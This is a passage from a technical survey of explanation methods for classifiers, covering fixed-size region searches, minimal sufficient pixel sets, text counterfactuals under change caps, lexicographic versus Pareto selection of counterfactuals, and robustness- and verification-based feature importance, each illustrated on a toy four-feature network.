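Another way to fix the size is to cut the image into regions and limit how many the search may choose. In *Less is More*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) usually start with 49 regions and look for the best set of at most k. Testing every set would take too long, so they use a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that improves the score most and never removes one.

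Greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if two conditions hold. Adding a region to the set must never lower the score, and the score must be submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it.

The four-feature network meets these conditions for preservation but not for deletion. When features are restored to an empty input, returns diminish, because b adds 0.7 if a is absent and nothing if a is present. Greedy preservation picks a, then c, then d, and is optimal at every size. When features are deleted, returns increase, because removing b does no damage while a is present and 0.7 once a is gone. Removing the greedy pair, c and d, does only 43% of the damage that removing a and b would do. Backup features such as b therefore make deletion harder than preservation for a greedy search.

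Chen and colleagues' score combines both directions:

score = 20 × consistency + 5 × collaboration + 0.05 × confidence + 0.01 × effectiveness

Consistency is high when the chosen regions alone resemble the target class in the network's internal features, and collaboration is high when the rest of the image does not. The two small terms reward confident predictions and regions that differ from one another. Chen and colleagues prove that the score is submodular if every added region contributes to the interpretation, a strong assumption for a real photograph.

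The weights from the previous section are now part of the effect. If the first two terms use the outputs of the four-feature network, the pair a and c scores 20 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2 = 19, and the pair a and b scores 20 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.7 = 17.5. With equal weights of 1, a and b would score higher, at 1.4 compared with 1.1, so the ratio of the weights determines whether the chosen pair includes the backup.

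A full greedy ranking of 49 regions requires scoring 1,225 candidate sets. Chen and colleagues reduce this to about 768 by picking both the most and the least important remaining regions in each round. On ImageBind, a large model that handles images, text and sound, this cut the time per image from 32 to 20 seconds.

They judged the rankings by the insertion score, which is the average class probability as the regions return in order of importance. The faster search lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.75, but the best method from other researchers scored only 0.56. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since the search optimises something close to what the insertion score measures. Like Singh and Namboodiri's ranking, a greedy ranking is always nested, so it can miss the best set at some sizes.

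### The smallest part that keeps the label

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) fixes the effect and minimises the set of pixels kept. These pixels must give the same top class as the whole image when a masking value replaces all the others, and no smaller subset of them can do the same. The paper calls such a set an explanation.

Such a set is minimal, but it may not be the smallest. Suppose the four-feature network's output had to stay at or above 0.3. Keeping c and d gives exactly 0.3, and neither is enough without the other, so the pair is minimal. Keeping a alone would also be enough, with half as many features.

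Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is minimal is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every classifier. Their tool, ReX, approximates the answer:

1. Split the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier with each combination of them hidden.
2. Give each rectangle a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other rectangles that must be hidden before hiding this one changes the class.
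3. Split the promising rectangles again, until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four score the same.
4. Repeat from 20 random starting splits, average the scores and rank the pixels.
5. Add pixels in order of rank until the original class returns.

Step 2 handles backups well. If the four rectangles behaved like a, b, c and d, hiding a would change the decision once b was hidden, so a and b would each score 1/2. Hiding c or d would never change the decision, so both would score 0. This reverses the ranking produced by removing one feature at a time.

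Step 5 then returns only a or only b, because either is enough. The same happens with photographs. Chockler and colleagues show one of a starfish in which four separate regions are each sufficient for the label. The final set always keeps the label, but it may include pixels that later additions made unnecessary.

To compare ReX with other methods, they applied step 5 to every method's ranking and measured how much of the image it took to restore the label. ReX needed the smallest average area in all 12 combinations of three networks and four datasets. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, it needed 3.3% of the image, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 10.3% for RISE.

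The network made more difference than the dataset:

| Network | Average area across the four datasets |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.0% to 4.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% to 3.6% |
| ViT | 14.0% to 22.1% |

Chockler and colleagues give 3% to 5% as the typical size, which is right for the first two networks but far too low for ViT. An area fixed at 5% for all three would usually be enough for ResNet50 and too little for ViT.

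The areas for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are also much smaller than most of those Fong and colleagues found. ReX's requirement is weaker, since the class only has to remain the top prediction and its raw score may fall. ReX can also keep scattered pixels, whereas an extremal mask has to be smooth. The networks and replacement values differ as well, so the two sets of areas are not directly comparable.

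### A cap on changed words

For text, the fixed size can be a cap on how many words may change. *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search* (Pope and Fern, 2021) presents CLOSS, which replaces tokens to achieve a required effect, a change in a classifier's label. By default, it may replace at most 15% of the tokens. It tries smaller changes first by adding one replacement at a time to its most promising candidates, and it stops when the label changes or it reaches the cap.

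Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on short film reviews and question-passage pairs, using two classifiers for each. With the 15% cap, it failed on 3.5% to 5.1% of the texts. Where it succeeded, it changed about 3% of the tokens on average, so the cap matters mainly for difficult texts.

They also tried caps of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. With looser caps, CLOSS and the methods they compared it with failed less often but produced less natural wording, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a language model gives the text a lower probability. Under a single cap, one method can also fail less often than another but produce less natural wording. For one classifier of question pairs, a tuned version of an older method, HotFlip, failed on 3.4% of the texts and CLOSS on 5.1%, but HotFlip's perplexity was 125, compared with 92 for CLOSS.

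The cap also affects which replacements the search is likely to choose. Before building a candidate, CLOSS estimates the value of each replacement by trying it in random combinations, each of which changes half as many tokens as the cap allows. With a higher cap, it therefore tests each replacement alongside more changes. When Pope and Fern left out this step for one classifier of film reviews, failures rose from 4.1% to 11.6% and the average share of changed tokens rose from 2.8% to 5.1%. They also saw pairs of replacements whose effects seemed to depend on each other, as with removing a and b.

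The average share of changed tokens excludes texts on which the search failed. A looser cap lets the search succeed on some of those texts, which tend to need more changes, so the average can rise even if the results for all other texts stay the same. A fair comparison of two caps requires either reporting the failure rate alongside the average or averaging only over texts on which the search succeeded under both caps.

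## Ordering the goals lexicographically or keeping the whole trade-off

In the four-feature network, removing c and removing d tied at a required damage of 0.1. Comparing the two on damage breaks the tie in favour of c. This is a lexicographic order, in which the second goal matters only among candidates that tie on the first, just as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. The analyst ranks the goals and needs no weight to convert one into the other.

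### Creating ties on purpose

A strict lexicographic order on size and damage gives useless answers. With damage first, the search removes all four features, because that does 1.0 damage and every other removal does at most 0.9. With size first, it removes nothing, because that is the smallest possible removal. The second goal matters only when removals tie on the first, and exact ties for the most damage are rare because damage takes so many different values. With damage first, a search on a photograph would blur another half of the picture to lower the probability by a further 0.0001.

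One repair is to measure damage only by whether the decision flips. In the four-feature network, the four removals that include both a and b flip the decision. These removals tie on damage, and the smallest of them is a and b alone. The threshold rules in the previous section work the same way. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) also describes such a rule for finding the fewest features that explain a prediction.

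The other fix is to set a tolerance and treat two candidates as tied when they differ by less than that amount. For each of several tolerances, the table shows the smallest removal whose damage is within that tolerance of the maximum damage.

| Tolerance | Removals that tie on damage | Smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all four | all four |
| 0.15 | all four; a, b and c | a, b and c |
| 0.25 | all four; a, b and c; a, b and d | a, b and c, or a, b and d |
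| 0.35 | every set with both a and b | a and b |
| 0.85 | every set with c, or with both a and b | c |

At a tolerance of 0.25, two sets of three features remain. If we compare them on damage again, this time without a tolerance, we select the set containing a, b and c.

Measured this way, a tolerance amounts to a damage threshold. Being within 0.35 of the maximum of 1.0 means doing at least 0.65 damage. A tolerance can therefore select c alone, which no weight can do. Putting size first with a tolerance works like fixing the size. A tolerance of one feature gives c, and a tolerance of two gives a and b. Unlike a fixed threshold, a tolerance depends on the best candidate found so far, so the threshold moves if the search later finds a better one.

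### A tournament with priorities

Doyle-Finch and Freitas built a lexicographic order into an evolutionary algorithm that searches for counterfactuals. The algorithm keeps a population of 20 altered versions of the input and repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones. It minimises four goals:

- validity, which is 0 if the desired class has a probability of at least 0.5, and otherwise the shortfall from 0.5
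- distance, the Gower distance from the original input
- sparsity, the number of changed features
- plausibility, the Gower distance to the nearest example in the training data

Validity comes first, because a candidate that leaves the decision unchanged is not a counterfactual. Plausibility comes last. Doyle-Finch and Freitas saw no clear reason to put distance before sparsity or the reverse, so they tested both orders. The tolerance was 0.01 for every goal. Each selection is a tournament:

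1. Draw candidates from the population. To choose a parent for the next generation, the algorithm draws two at random. To choose the final answer, it takes the whole last generation without duplicates.
2. Find the best candidate on the first goal and discard any that are more than 0.01 worse.
3. If several candidates remain, do the same with the next goal.
4. If several remain after the last goal, set the tolerance to 0 and go through the goals again. Choose at random between any that still tie.

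Anyone reimplementing this should restore the tolerance after step 4. The printed pseudocode does not, so one complete tie would leave every later tournament in that generation with no tolerance.

Doyle-Finch and Freitas argue that people find it easier to say which goal matters more than to say how much more. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and the effect of 0.01 depends on the goal. The number of changed features is a whole number, so only equal counts tie. The Gower distance is an average over all features, so a distance of 0.01 is equivalent to moving one numerical feature by 8% of its range in a table with 8 features, but by 23% in a table with 23. Doyle-Finch and Freitas suggest that tuning a separate tolerance for each goal could improve the results.

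### Circular preferences

A tolerance can also make preferences run in a circle. Suppose three candidates differ in how far they fall short of the target probability and in how many features they change:

| Candidate | Shortfall | Features changed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 |
| Y | 0.008 | 2 |
| Z | 0.016 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, Y beats X because their shortfalls count as tied and Y changes fewer features. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because its shortfall is 0.016 smaller, which exceeds the tolerance. The outcome of selection by two-candidate tournaments therefore depends on which candidates are paired.

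Comparing all three at once gives a definite answer, Y, because X and Y are both within 0.01 of the best shortfall and Y is smaller. But Z would have won if X had not been in the population, so the presence of a losing candidate can change the winner. Y is also a poor choice, because only X changes the decision.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a formal reason to avoid such circles. It considers explanation methods that always return an answer, suggest only values that differ from the current ones, and always change the decision. It proves that every such method is equivalent to choosing the top option in a ranking with no circular preferences. Pairwise comparison with a tolerance does not produce such a ranking.

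Fixed bands would remove the circle. If shortfalls from 0 to 0.01 form one band and those from 0.01 to 0.02 the next, X and Y tie and both always beat Z. But two almost equal shortfalls on either side of a boundary no longer tie. For validity, it is simpler to use no tolerance. Valid candidates all have a shortfall of exactly 0, so they still tie, and the remaining goals determine the choice among them. X would then win every comparison.

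### Packing the order into one number

The search in *GeCo* puts valid candidates first and then prefers the nearest, using a single score. Lower scores are better, and p is the probability of the desired class:

- if p is above 0.5: score = distance
- otherwise: score = distance + 1 + (1 − p)

This works because the distance never exceeds 1. Every valid candidate scores at most 1, and every invalid one scores at least 1.5. A valid candidate at a distance of 0.9 therefore ranks ahead of an invalid one at 0.05 with p = 0.49, which scores 1.56. Because each candidate has one fixed score, the ranking cannot be circular.

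The same method works for the four-feature network. The score is the number of removed features, plus 5 if the decision stays positive. Removing a and b scores 2, removing nothing scores 5, and removing c scores 6. Any number larger than 4 would work in place of the 5, because at most four features can be removed.

The ordering is lexicographic only between valid and invalid candidates. Among invalid candidates, the score adds distance and shortfall with equal weight. A candidate at a distance of 0.05 with p = 0.30 scores 1.75 and ranks ahead of one at a distance of 0.20 with p = 0.42, which scores 1.78, even though the second is closer to flipping the decision. The distance is a weighted sum of the share of features changed, the average change and the largest change. Doyle-Finch and Freitas object that these weights are largely arbitrary, and cite an experiment in which raising the weight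 on the number of changed features led to counterfactuals that changed one feature by a large amount.

A strict priority can still produce several answers. By default, the search in *GeCo* keeps the 100 best candidates in each generation. It stops and returns the top five once they are all valid and no new candidate has displaced any of them.

### Pareto fronts

An analyst who cannot rank the goals can keep the whole Pareto front, which is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

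For deletion in the four-feature network, five of the 16 combinations are on the trade-off curve, or front: removing nothing, {c}, {a, b}, {a, b, c} and all four features. Removing {c, d} is not on the front because removing {a, b} does more damage at the same size.

The front for preservation, where the goals are to keep few features and a high output, gives more information about backups:

| Features kept | Sets on the front | Output |
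|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | a; b | 0.7 |
| 2 | a and c; b and c | 0.9 |
| 3 | a, c and d; b, c and d | 1.0 |

The set of all four features is not on the front, because three are enough for an output of 1.0. Every non-empty set on the front contains either a or b but never both, so the front shows both alternatives, whereas a search for one sufficient set returns only one of them.

The front also contains extremes that nobody would choose. For example, the empty feature set preserves none of the output, but it stays on the front because every other set is larger.

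### Priorities against a front on tabular data

MOC (multi-objective counterfactuals), one of the methods in the *counterfactuals* package, searches for a Pareto front over the same four goals as the lexicographic algorithm. It uses an adapted version of NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm that ranks candidates by dominance and favours those that differ from the rest. Doyle-Finch and Freitas reused as much of MOC's code as they could and replaced its Pareto-based selection with their tournament. Both algorithms ran with the same population size and number of generations.

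They compared the algorithms on neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, each trained on five datasets about income, reoffending, diabetes and credit. For most of the 15 combinations, they explained about 50 negative decisions. They ran each combination with and without an extra term for resilience, which measures whether a counterfactual still works if the person overshoots it. For example, someone who needs a salary of £50,000 to get a loan should still get it at £55,000. The table gives averages over all 30 experiments.

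| Measure | MOC | Validity, then distance | Validity, then sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals | 45.2% | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| Distance from the original | 0.042 | 0.058 | 0.061 |
| Features changed | 1.86 | 1.73 | 1.58 |
| Distance to nearest training example | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.069 |

The two priority orders gave similar results, so it mattered little here whether distance or sparsity came first. The large gap in validity is not a like-for-like comparison, because the lexicographic algorithm returned one answer per input, while MOC returned a front of about 69. A front can contain many invalid answers and still offer plenty of valid ones.

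The *counterfactuals* package has a function that removes invalid candidates, meaning those that miss the target. It also has an optional penalty for such candidates, but in the package's worked example 42 of the 82 candidates missed the target even with the penalty on. *COUNTARFACTUALS* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) presents a modified MOC that returns only valid candidates. *MCD* (2023), which adapts counterfactual search to engineering design, criticises MOC for not separating hard constraints from soft ones.

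Filtering would probably also change the distances. An invalid candidate can stay very close to the original because it does not have to flip the decision, so MOC's average of 0.042 may understate the distance of its valid candidates. A fairer test would filter MOC's front and then choose one member by the same priorities. That would show whether priorities improve the search or only the final choice. Doyle-Finch and Freitas do not report such a test, but they do note that the shared settings had been tuned for MOC, which biases the comparison in MOC's favor.

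They also compared each lexicographic answer with every member of MOC's front for the same input. In 90% to 91% of the pairs, neither dominated the other, because a candidate that is better on even one of the four goals cannot be dominated. MOC's candidate dominated in 8% to 9%, and the lexicographic answer dominated in 0.5%. When they compared the pairs by the lexicographic rule instead, the lexicographic answer won 82% or 88% of the comparisons, depending on the priority order, so each criterion favoured the algorithm designed for it.

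The 8% to 9% understates how often MOC found something better. An invalid candidate cannot dominate a valid one, so most of the dominating candidates must come from the 45% of MOC's candidates that were valid. By a rough calculation, about a fifth of those valid candidates dominated the lexicographic answer. The percentages also count pairs rather than inputs. One dominating candidate among an input's 69 shows that the lexicographic answer could have been improved on one goal without worsening the others, and far more than 9% of inputs may have had such a candidate.

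Putting validity first did not guarantee a valid answer. For support vector machines on the FICO credit data, without the resilience term, only 42% to 43% of the lexicographic answers were valid, compared with 17% of MOC's. The invalid lexicographic answers missed the target probability by about 0.09 on average, so the search had failed to find a good candidate. For random forests on the same data, 74% to 77% were valid, and the invalid ones missed by only about 0.004, which is within the tolerance of 0.01. The search may therefore have chosen them over valid answers because they were closer to the original.

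Adding resilience raised the average share of valid answers from 89% to 98%. This may be partly because a fully resilient counterfactual then gets a validity score of −1 instead of 0, so a near miss no longer ties with it.

### Evidence from masks

These comparisons cover tables with 8 to 23 features, where a counterfactual typically changes one or two. A mask for a photograph has hundreds of cells or more. There seems to be no published direct comparison of lexicographic and Pareto selection on image or text masks. Recent image methods use other approaches. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) limits how much of the image can stay visible and searches for the mask that best preserves the output.

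The closest evidence comes from *Multi-SpaCE* (Refoyo and Luengo, 2025), which works on time series. *Multi-SpaCE* uses masks of zeros and ones to choose which values in a recording to replace, and takes the replacements from the most similar recording of a different class. Its search has four goals: a high probability for the new class, few replaced values, few separate stretches of change and a plausible result. If a mask does not change the class, the search subtracts 100 from its score on every goal. Scores otherwise stay close to the range from 0 to 1, so masks that change the class always score higher on all four goals than masks that don't. The search therefore gives strict priority to changing the class, but does not rank the four goals against each other.

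Every counterfactual that Refoyo and Luengo evaluated was valid, on all 25 datasets. On the ten datasets with several channels, such as recordings from several sensors, the best competing method was valid in 90% to 100% of cases, and another method's rate fell as low as 8%. The penalty that gives validity priority is probably only part of the reason, because the search also starts again with masks that replace more values if it finds no valid mask in its first 50 generations. Replacing every value turns the recording into its neighbour from the other class, so a valid mask should always exist. Refoyo and Luengo did not compare their method with the same search without the penalty, so the results do not isolate its effect.

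### A front of image explanations

In *MOXIE*, Chowdhury and Dubey (2026) compute Pareto fronts for medical images. They divide each image into about 100 segments and search for sets of segments to keep, blacking out the rest. One goal is for the classifier's confidence to stay close to its original value, and the other is to keep a small percentage of the segments. Each search tests 2,500 candidates.

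One of their examples is a photograph of a skin cancer that the network classified with a confidence of 0.99. Three members of its front are:

| Segments kept | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.02 |
| 22% | 0.20 |
| 36% | 0.69 |

Keeping only LIME's five highest-scoring segments, about 5% of the total, left the confidence near zero. A reader who saw only those five would not know that they cannot support the prediction by themselves. The smallest of the three sets mainly covers the centre of the lesion. The larger sets add surrounding skin and parts of the image border, but they also drop some segments that the smaller ones keep. Merging the sets or showing only the largest would hide these differences.

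Chowdhury and Dubey conclude that the classifier's confidence depends on regions beyond the lesion. Some of the differences between the sets may be due to chance, because 2,500 candidates are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 100 segments. Guaranteeing that counterfactuals are Pareto-optimal can take a lot of computation even for tabular data. In one test in *P²CE*, a method with that guarantee took 100 seconds, while one without it took less than a second.

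Chowdhury and Dubey compared their fronts with LIME using the hypervolume, which for two goals is the area between the front and a worst-case point, with larger being better. Their fronts had a larger hypervolume than LIME on all 50 images from each of two datasets. This is weak evidence, because adding members to a front cannot reduce its hypervolume, and LIME had only one answer per run.

The share of LIME's answers that the front dominates is more informative. It was 94% to 97% for the skin images but only 27% to 39% for the blood cell images. Most of LIME's answers for blood cells were undominated because they were small rather than good. In 76% to 80% of those images, the confidence changed by more than 0.9 when only LIME's segments were visible. The high share for skin is partly due to the sample. The network assigned 38 of the 50 skin images to one class and stayed almost fully confident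 with only about 1% of the image visible, which suggests that it assigns nearly black images to that class anyway. Without those 38 images, the share was 80% to 90%.

How size is measured also matters. Two of the four segmentation methods seemed to need fewer segments, but their segments varied in size. In Chowdhury and Dubey's examples, the sets with fewer segments covered more of the image. Measuring size by area would avoid this problem.

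### One answer or several

A single answer is most useful when someone has to act on it. A person who has been refused a loan needs a change that would reverse the decision, and a list of 69 candidates, half of them invalid, is much less helpful. A single answer also suits automated comparisons across thousands of inputs, where nobody will inspect each front. In both cases, the priorities should be clear in advance. If swapping two goals changes the answer and there is no good reason for either order, the single answer reflects an arbitrary choice.

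Several answers are better than one for finding out what a network relies on, because alternative sets of features can reveal backups. They also help when the user's preferences are unknown. *counterfactuals* argues that a set of counterfactuals is more valuable than a single one because different changes can be equally good, and a set is more likely to include one that suits the user.

Averaging a front into one map loses this advantage. In *Evolved Explainable Classifications for Lymph Node Metastases*, Palatnik de Sousa, Vellasco and Costa da Silva (2020) search for good ways to divide a tissue image into segments, then average the resulting LIME maps to get a consensus between plausible explanations. Averaging is reasonable if the maps differ mainly in their segment boundaries, but misleading if they are true alternatives. In the preservation front of the four-feature network, c appears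 in four sets, a and b in three each, and d in two. An average would therefore rank c first, although keeping a or b alone gives an output of 0.7 and keeping c alone gives only 0.2.

One search can give both kinds of answer. The analyst can discard the invalid candidates, keep the front of the rest, and use a priority order to choose which member to show first. For deletion in the four-feature network, this leaves three members: a and b; a, b and c; and all four features. If size is the next priority, the pair a and b is shown first. The filter discards c alone because deleting it does not flip the decision, so an analyst who also wants to know the most damaging single removal needs the unfiltered front as well.

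## Finding the smallest change that flips the decision

When only the decision matters, the analyst can search for the smallest change that flips it instead of choosing a perturbation size in advance. The analyst then measures each feature's importance by how much it had to change. The evolutionary searches in the previous section had the same goal, along with others. The search also finds the new feature values, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a replacement value.

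### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. One of their examples is a person who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have received it with £45,000. To find such a statement, they search for an altered input x′ that minimises this sum:

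weight × (output for x′ − target output)² + distance from x to x′

They raise the weight until the output is close enough to the target. Because a search can get stuck, they run several from random starting points and keep the best result.

Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool a classifier, were already solving the same problem. One of their methods, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name", since the two searches have the same solution if they use the same distance. In practice the distances differ. Most adversarial methods favour tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a loan applicant needs a change to a few features. The altered input should also be one that could really occur (see the next section).

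For tables of personal data, Wachter and colleagues recommend the L1 norm, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of the feature's values from their own median, and a single outlier hardly affects it. They compared distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. One white student had a prediction above the average, and the search looked for the nearest input with an average prediction:

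| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| original input | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| L2, raw units | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| L2, scaled by spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| L1, scaled by spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

In raw units, one grade point counts as much as one exam point, so the search lowers the grade average to an impossible negative value. With the last distance, the grade average does not change. A reader who treated these changes as importance scores would conclude from one row that grades matter most and from another that they don't matter.

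When the search could use only the two recorded values for race, the nearest counterfactual for each black student in the example included a change of race to white, under every distance. This is evidence that their predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not show race was irrelevant to their predictions. A counterfactual includes only the smallest change that flips the decision, and a feature it leaves unchanged may still have influenced the prediction.

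### How the norm changes the answer

To flip the decision of the four-feature network, a change has to bring the output from 1.0 down to the threshold of 0.5 and then a hair further. Lowering a and b by a total of 1 does no damage, because their sum is still at least 1. Beyond that, each further unit does 0.7 damage, compared with 0.2 for c and 0.1 for d. Using only a and b therefore takes a total change of 1 + 0.5 / 0.7 = 1.71, and no other change is smaller by L1. The other norms give different answers:

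| Norm | Change in a | Change in b | Change in c | Change in d | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 1.71 |
| L2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.18 |
| maximum | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

L1 makes c and d look irrelevant, while the maximum norm makes all four features look equally important. The L2 changes are in the ratio 7 : 7 : 2 : 1, the same as the damage per unit once a + b is below 1. The same pattern holds whenever the boundary between two decisions is locally flat. L1 puts the whole change into the features with the steepest effect, the maximum norm moves every feature that has any effect by the same amount, and L2 moves each feature in proportion to its effect. L2 is therefore the most informative of the three for scoring features, and L1 is the best for short advice.

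The smallest L1 change is also not unique. Lowering a by 1 and b by 0.71 is just as small as lowering both by 0.86, so only the total change is meaningful.

Unlike removing one feature at a time, all three norms show that a and b matter. But a gradient search from the intact input still gets stuck after lowering only c and d. Wachter and colleagues' random starts help because a + b is below 1 for half of all starting points drawn uniformly from the possible inputs.

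### Training a network to produce flips

A separate search for every input is slow. FIMAP (feature importance by minimal adversarial perturbation), which Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, in *FIMAP*, introduced, does the searching once, during training. It uses two neural networks:

1. The first learns to imitate the decisions of the model under study. The model itself can then be of any kind, including one without gradients.
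2. The second takes an input and returns a change to it. Training rewards changes that make the first network give the opposite decision, and subtracts a weight times the squared size of the change.

Each feature's importance score is the amount it moves in the smallest change that flips the decision, with the sign reversed. For example, if raising a feature would flip the decision, the feature gets a negative score, meaning that its current value counts against the current decision.

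On an artificial dataset with two features, FIMAP's scores pointed in nearly the same direction as LIME's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.936, where 1 means identical directions. LIME took 214 seconds to explain 2,000 points, while FIMAP took 53.5 seconds to train and 0.013 seconds to explain them all. Agreement on two features is limited evidence that the methods would agree on data with hundreds, but FIMAP should also be faster in any application that needs many explanations of one model.

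FIMAP's changes are larger than needed to flip the decision. In one test, the model distinguished handwritten 8s from 3s, and FIMAP's change to an 8 took the imitating network from 99% confident in "8" to almost 100% confident in "3". The smallest change that flips the decision would have left its confidence near 50%. FIMAP overshoots because training keeps rewarding confidence after the decision has flipped. Only the size weight limits this, so the difficulties of choosing a weight remain.

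The size of a change is harder to measure when a table mixes numbers and categories, because each kind needs its own weight. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues used weights of 0.1 for numbers and 2.0 for categories on census data, where a random forest predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. One change that flipped the prediction raised a person's age from 36 to 40.5 and weekly hours from 40 to 42.7, and changed their race from black to white. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues acknowledge that the two weights determine whether four years of age is a larger change than a change of race. Another flip, towards a higher income, changed a woman to a man but also cut education from 9 years to 5, which is strange for a minimal change in that direction. They suspect correlations in the forest's decision boundary but did not establish the cause.

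### Flips in which only some features may move

A single smallest flip shows one route to another decision. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure instead how hard a flip becomes when only a chosen set of features may change:

robustness of a set = size of the smallest change that flips the decision and alters only features in the set

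They use the smallest change that flips the decision to test a proposed set of important features in two ways. If only the important features can change, a small change should flip the decision. If those features are held fixed and all the others can change, flipping it should take a large change. These tests correspond to deletion and preservation but need no replacement value, which avoids a bias they describe in methods that paint removed pixels black. Those methods tend to miss dark objects, such as a black dog.

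For the four-feature network, with L2 as the size and every feature kept between 0 and 1, the results are:

| Features that may move | Smallest flip |
|---|---|
| any one feature | none exists |
| c and d | none exists |
| b, c and d | none exists |
| a and b | 1.21 |
| a, b and c | 1.19 |
| all four | 1.18 |

The smallest change that flips the decision is only slightly smaller when c and d can vary along with a and b, so almost all of the network's vulnerability is to changes in a and b. Holding either a or b constant prevents a flip.

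In the first row, no single feature can flip the decision, so any search that builds the set one feature at a time has no basis for choosing the first one. Hsieh and colleagues' method, Greedy-AS, therefore scores each candidate by its average effect when it is added to the set along with a random selection of the remaining features. About half of those selections contain b, so a's score includes the flips that a and b cause together.

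They compared it with other methods by gradually enlarging the set of important features and measuring the area under the resulting curve. A larger area is better when the important features are held fixed, and a smaller area is better when only those features can change.

| Method | Handwritten digits, fixed | Handwritten digits, moving | ImageNet, fixed | ImageNet, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
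| Greedy-AS | 98.0 | 82.8 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| gradient | 88.0 | 91.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 |
| removing one feature at a time | 74.1 | 104.4 | 22.3 | 58.5 |
| Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual | 69.9 | 102.8 | 27.1 | 46.1 |
| random order | 64.4 | 193.8 | 18.0 | 56.1 |

Greedy-AS optimises these measures, so its lead is expected, and the other rows are more informative. On ImageNet, ranking features by removing them one at a time did slightly worse than ranking them randomly when only the features ranked as important could be changed. On the digits, fixing the features that the counterfactual changed most made the decision only a little harder to flip than fixing random ones, evidently because small changes to other features could still flip it.

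### The largest box of harmless changes

Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018), in *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, instead look for the largest range of changes that leaves the decision unchanged. Each feature i may fall by up to uᵢ and rise by up to vᵢ, and these ranges form a box around the input. The search maximises the sum of all the uᵢ and vᵢ while ensuring that no combination of changes inside the box alters the class. A feature with a narrow range is important because it can move only a little before a flip becomes possible.

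In the four-feature network, features can only fall from their value of 1. Letting c and d fall to 0 uses up 0.3 of the 0.5 damage the decision can absorb. The remaining 0.2 allows a and b to fall by a total of 1 + 0.2 / 0.7 = 1.29. The largest box therefore has sides of 1 for c and d and, for example, 0.64 each for a and b, which marks a and b as important. But a box with sides of 1 for a and 0.29 for b is equally large, and an analyst who got this box would think a was as unimportant as d.

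Finding the exact box is too hard for a real network, because the condition covers infinitely many combinations. Hara and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation based on its gradients at the input. The task then becomes a linear programme, which existing software solves efficiently. The approximation holds only near the input, so they cap every uᵢ and vᵢ at 0.1. This cap is itself a perturbation size chosen in advance, and it has the same weakness as other small sizes. In the four-feature network, every side would reach the cap and every feature would get a score of zero.

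A photograph has about 150,000 pixel values, and their small effects can add up to flip the decision even under the cap. Hara and colleagues tested the method on 200 animal photographs with the classifier VGG16, using one pair of limits for each patch of 8 by 8 pixels in each colour channel. They greyed out the lowest-scoring pixels first, and few predictions changed even when half the image was grey. In one photograph of a bear, their method marked the whole body as important, while the other methods marked only the head. They suggest that changes to the body could also have altered the predicted class.

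### Proving that no flip exists

Hsieh and colleagues estimate the smallest change that flips the decision by attacking the network, which means following gradients towards a different class. If an attack finds a flip of size 2, the smallest flip is at most 2, but the attack may have missed a smaller one. Verification methods give a lower bound by proving that no change within a given distance of the input, called the radius, can alter the decision.

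Such a proof can also identify important features. A set of features is a verified explanation if holding those features fixed guarantees the same decision however the others change within the radius. ReX finds similar sufficient sets, but it tests them with a single masking value instead of every value in that range.

The radius is again a size that the analyst sets in advance, and it strongly affects the explanation. In the four-feature network, suppose every feature that is not held may fall by up to the radius:

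| Radius | Smallest sets that guarantee the decision |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | nothing needs to be held |
| 0.72 | any one feature |
| 0.78 | a, b or c |
| 0.82 | a or b |
| 1 | a or b |

The change from the first row to the second comes at about 0.71, the size of the smallest flip by the maximum norm. Just above that radius, the decision barely flips, so fixing even d is enough to prevent the flip, and d seems as important as a. Features a and b stand out only above 0.8. A verified explanation should therefore always come with its radius, and preferably with explanations at a few other radii.

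The simplest way to prove such a statement is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example with three inputs, where two are held at 1 and the third can take any value from 0 to 1. One hidden unit then has a range of 3 to 5. Passing all the ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for the first class and 46 to 55 for the second. These ranges do not overlap, so the second class always wins, and the two held inputs are a verified explanation.

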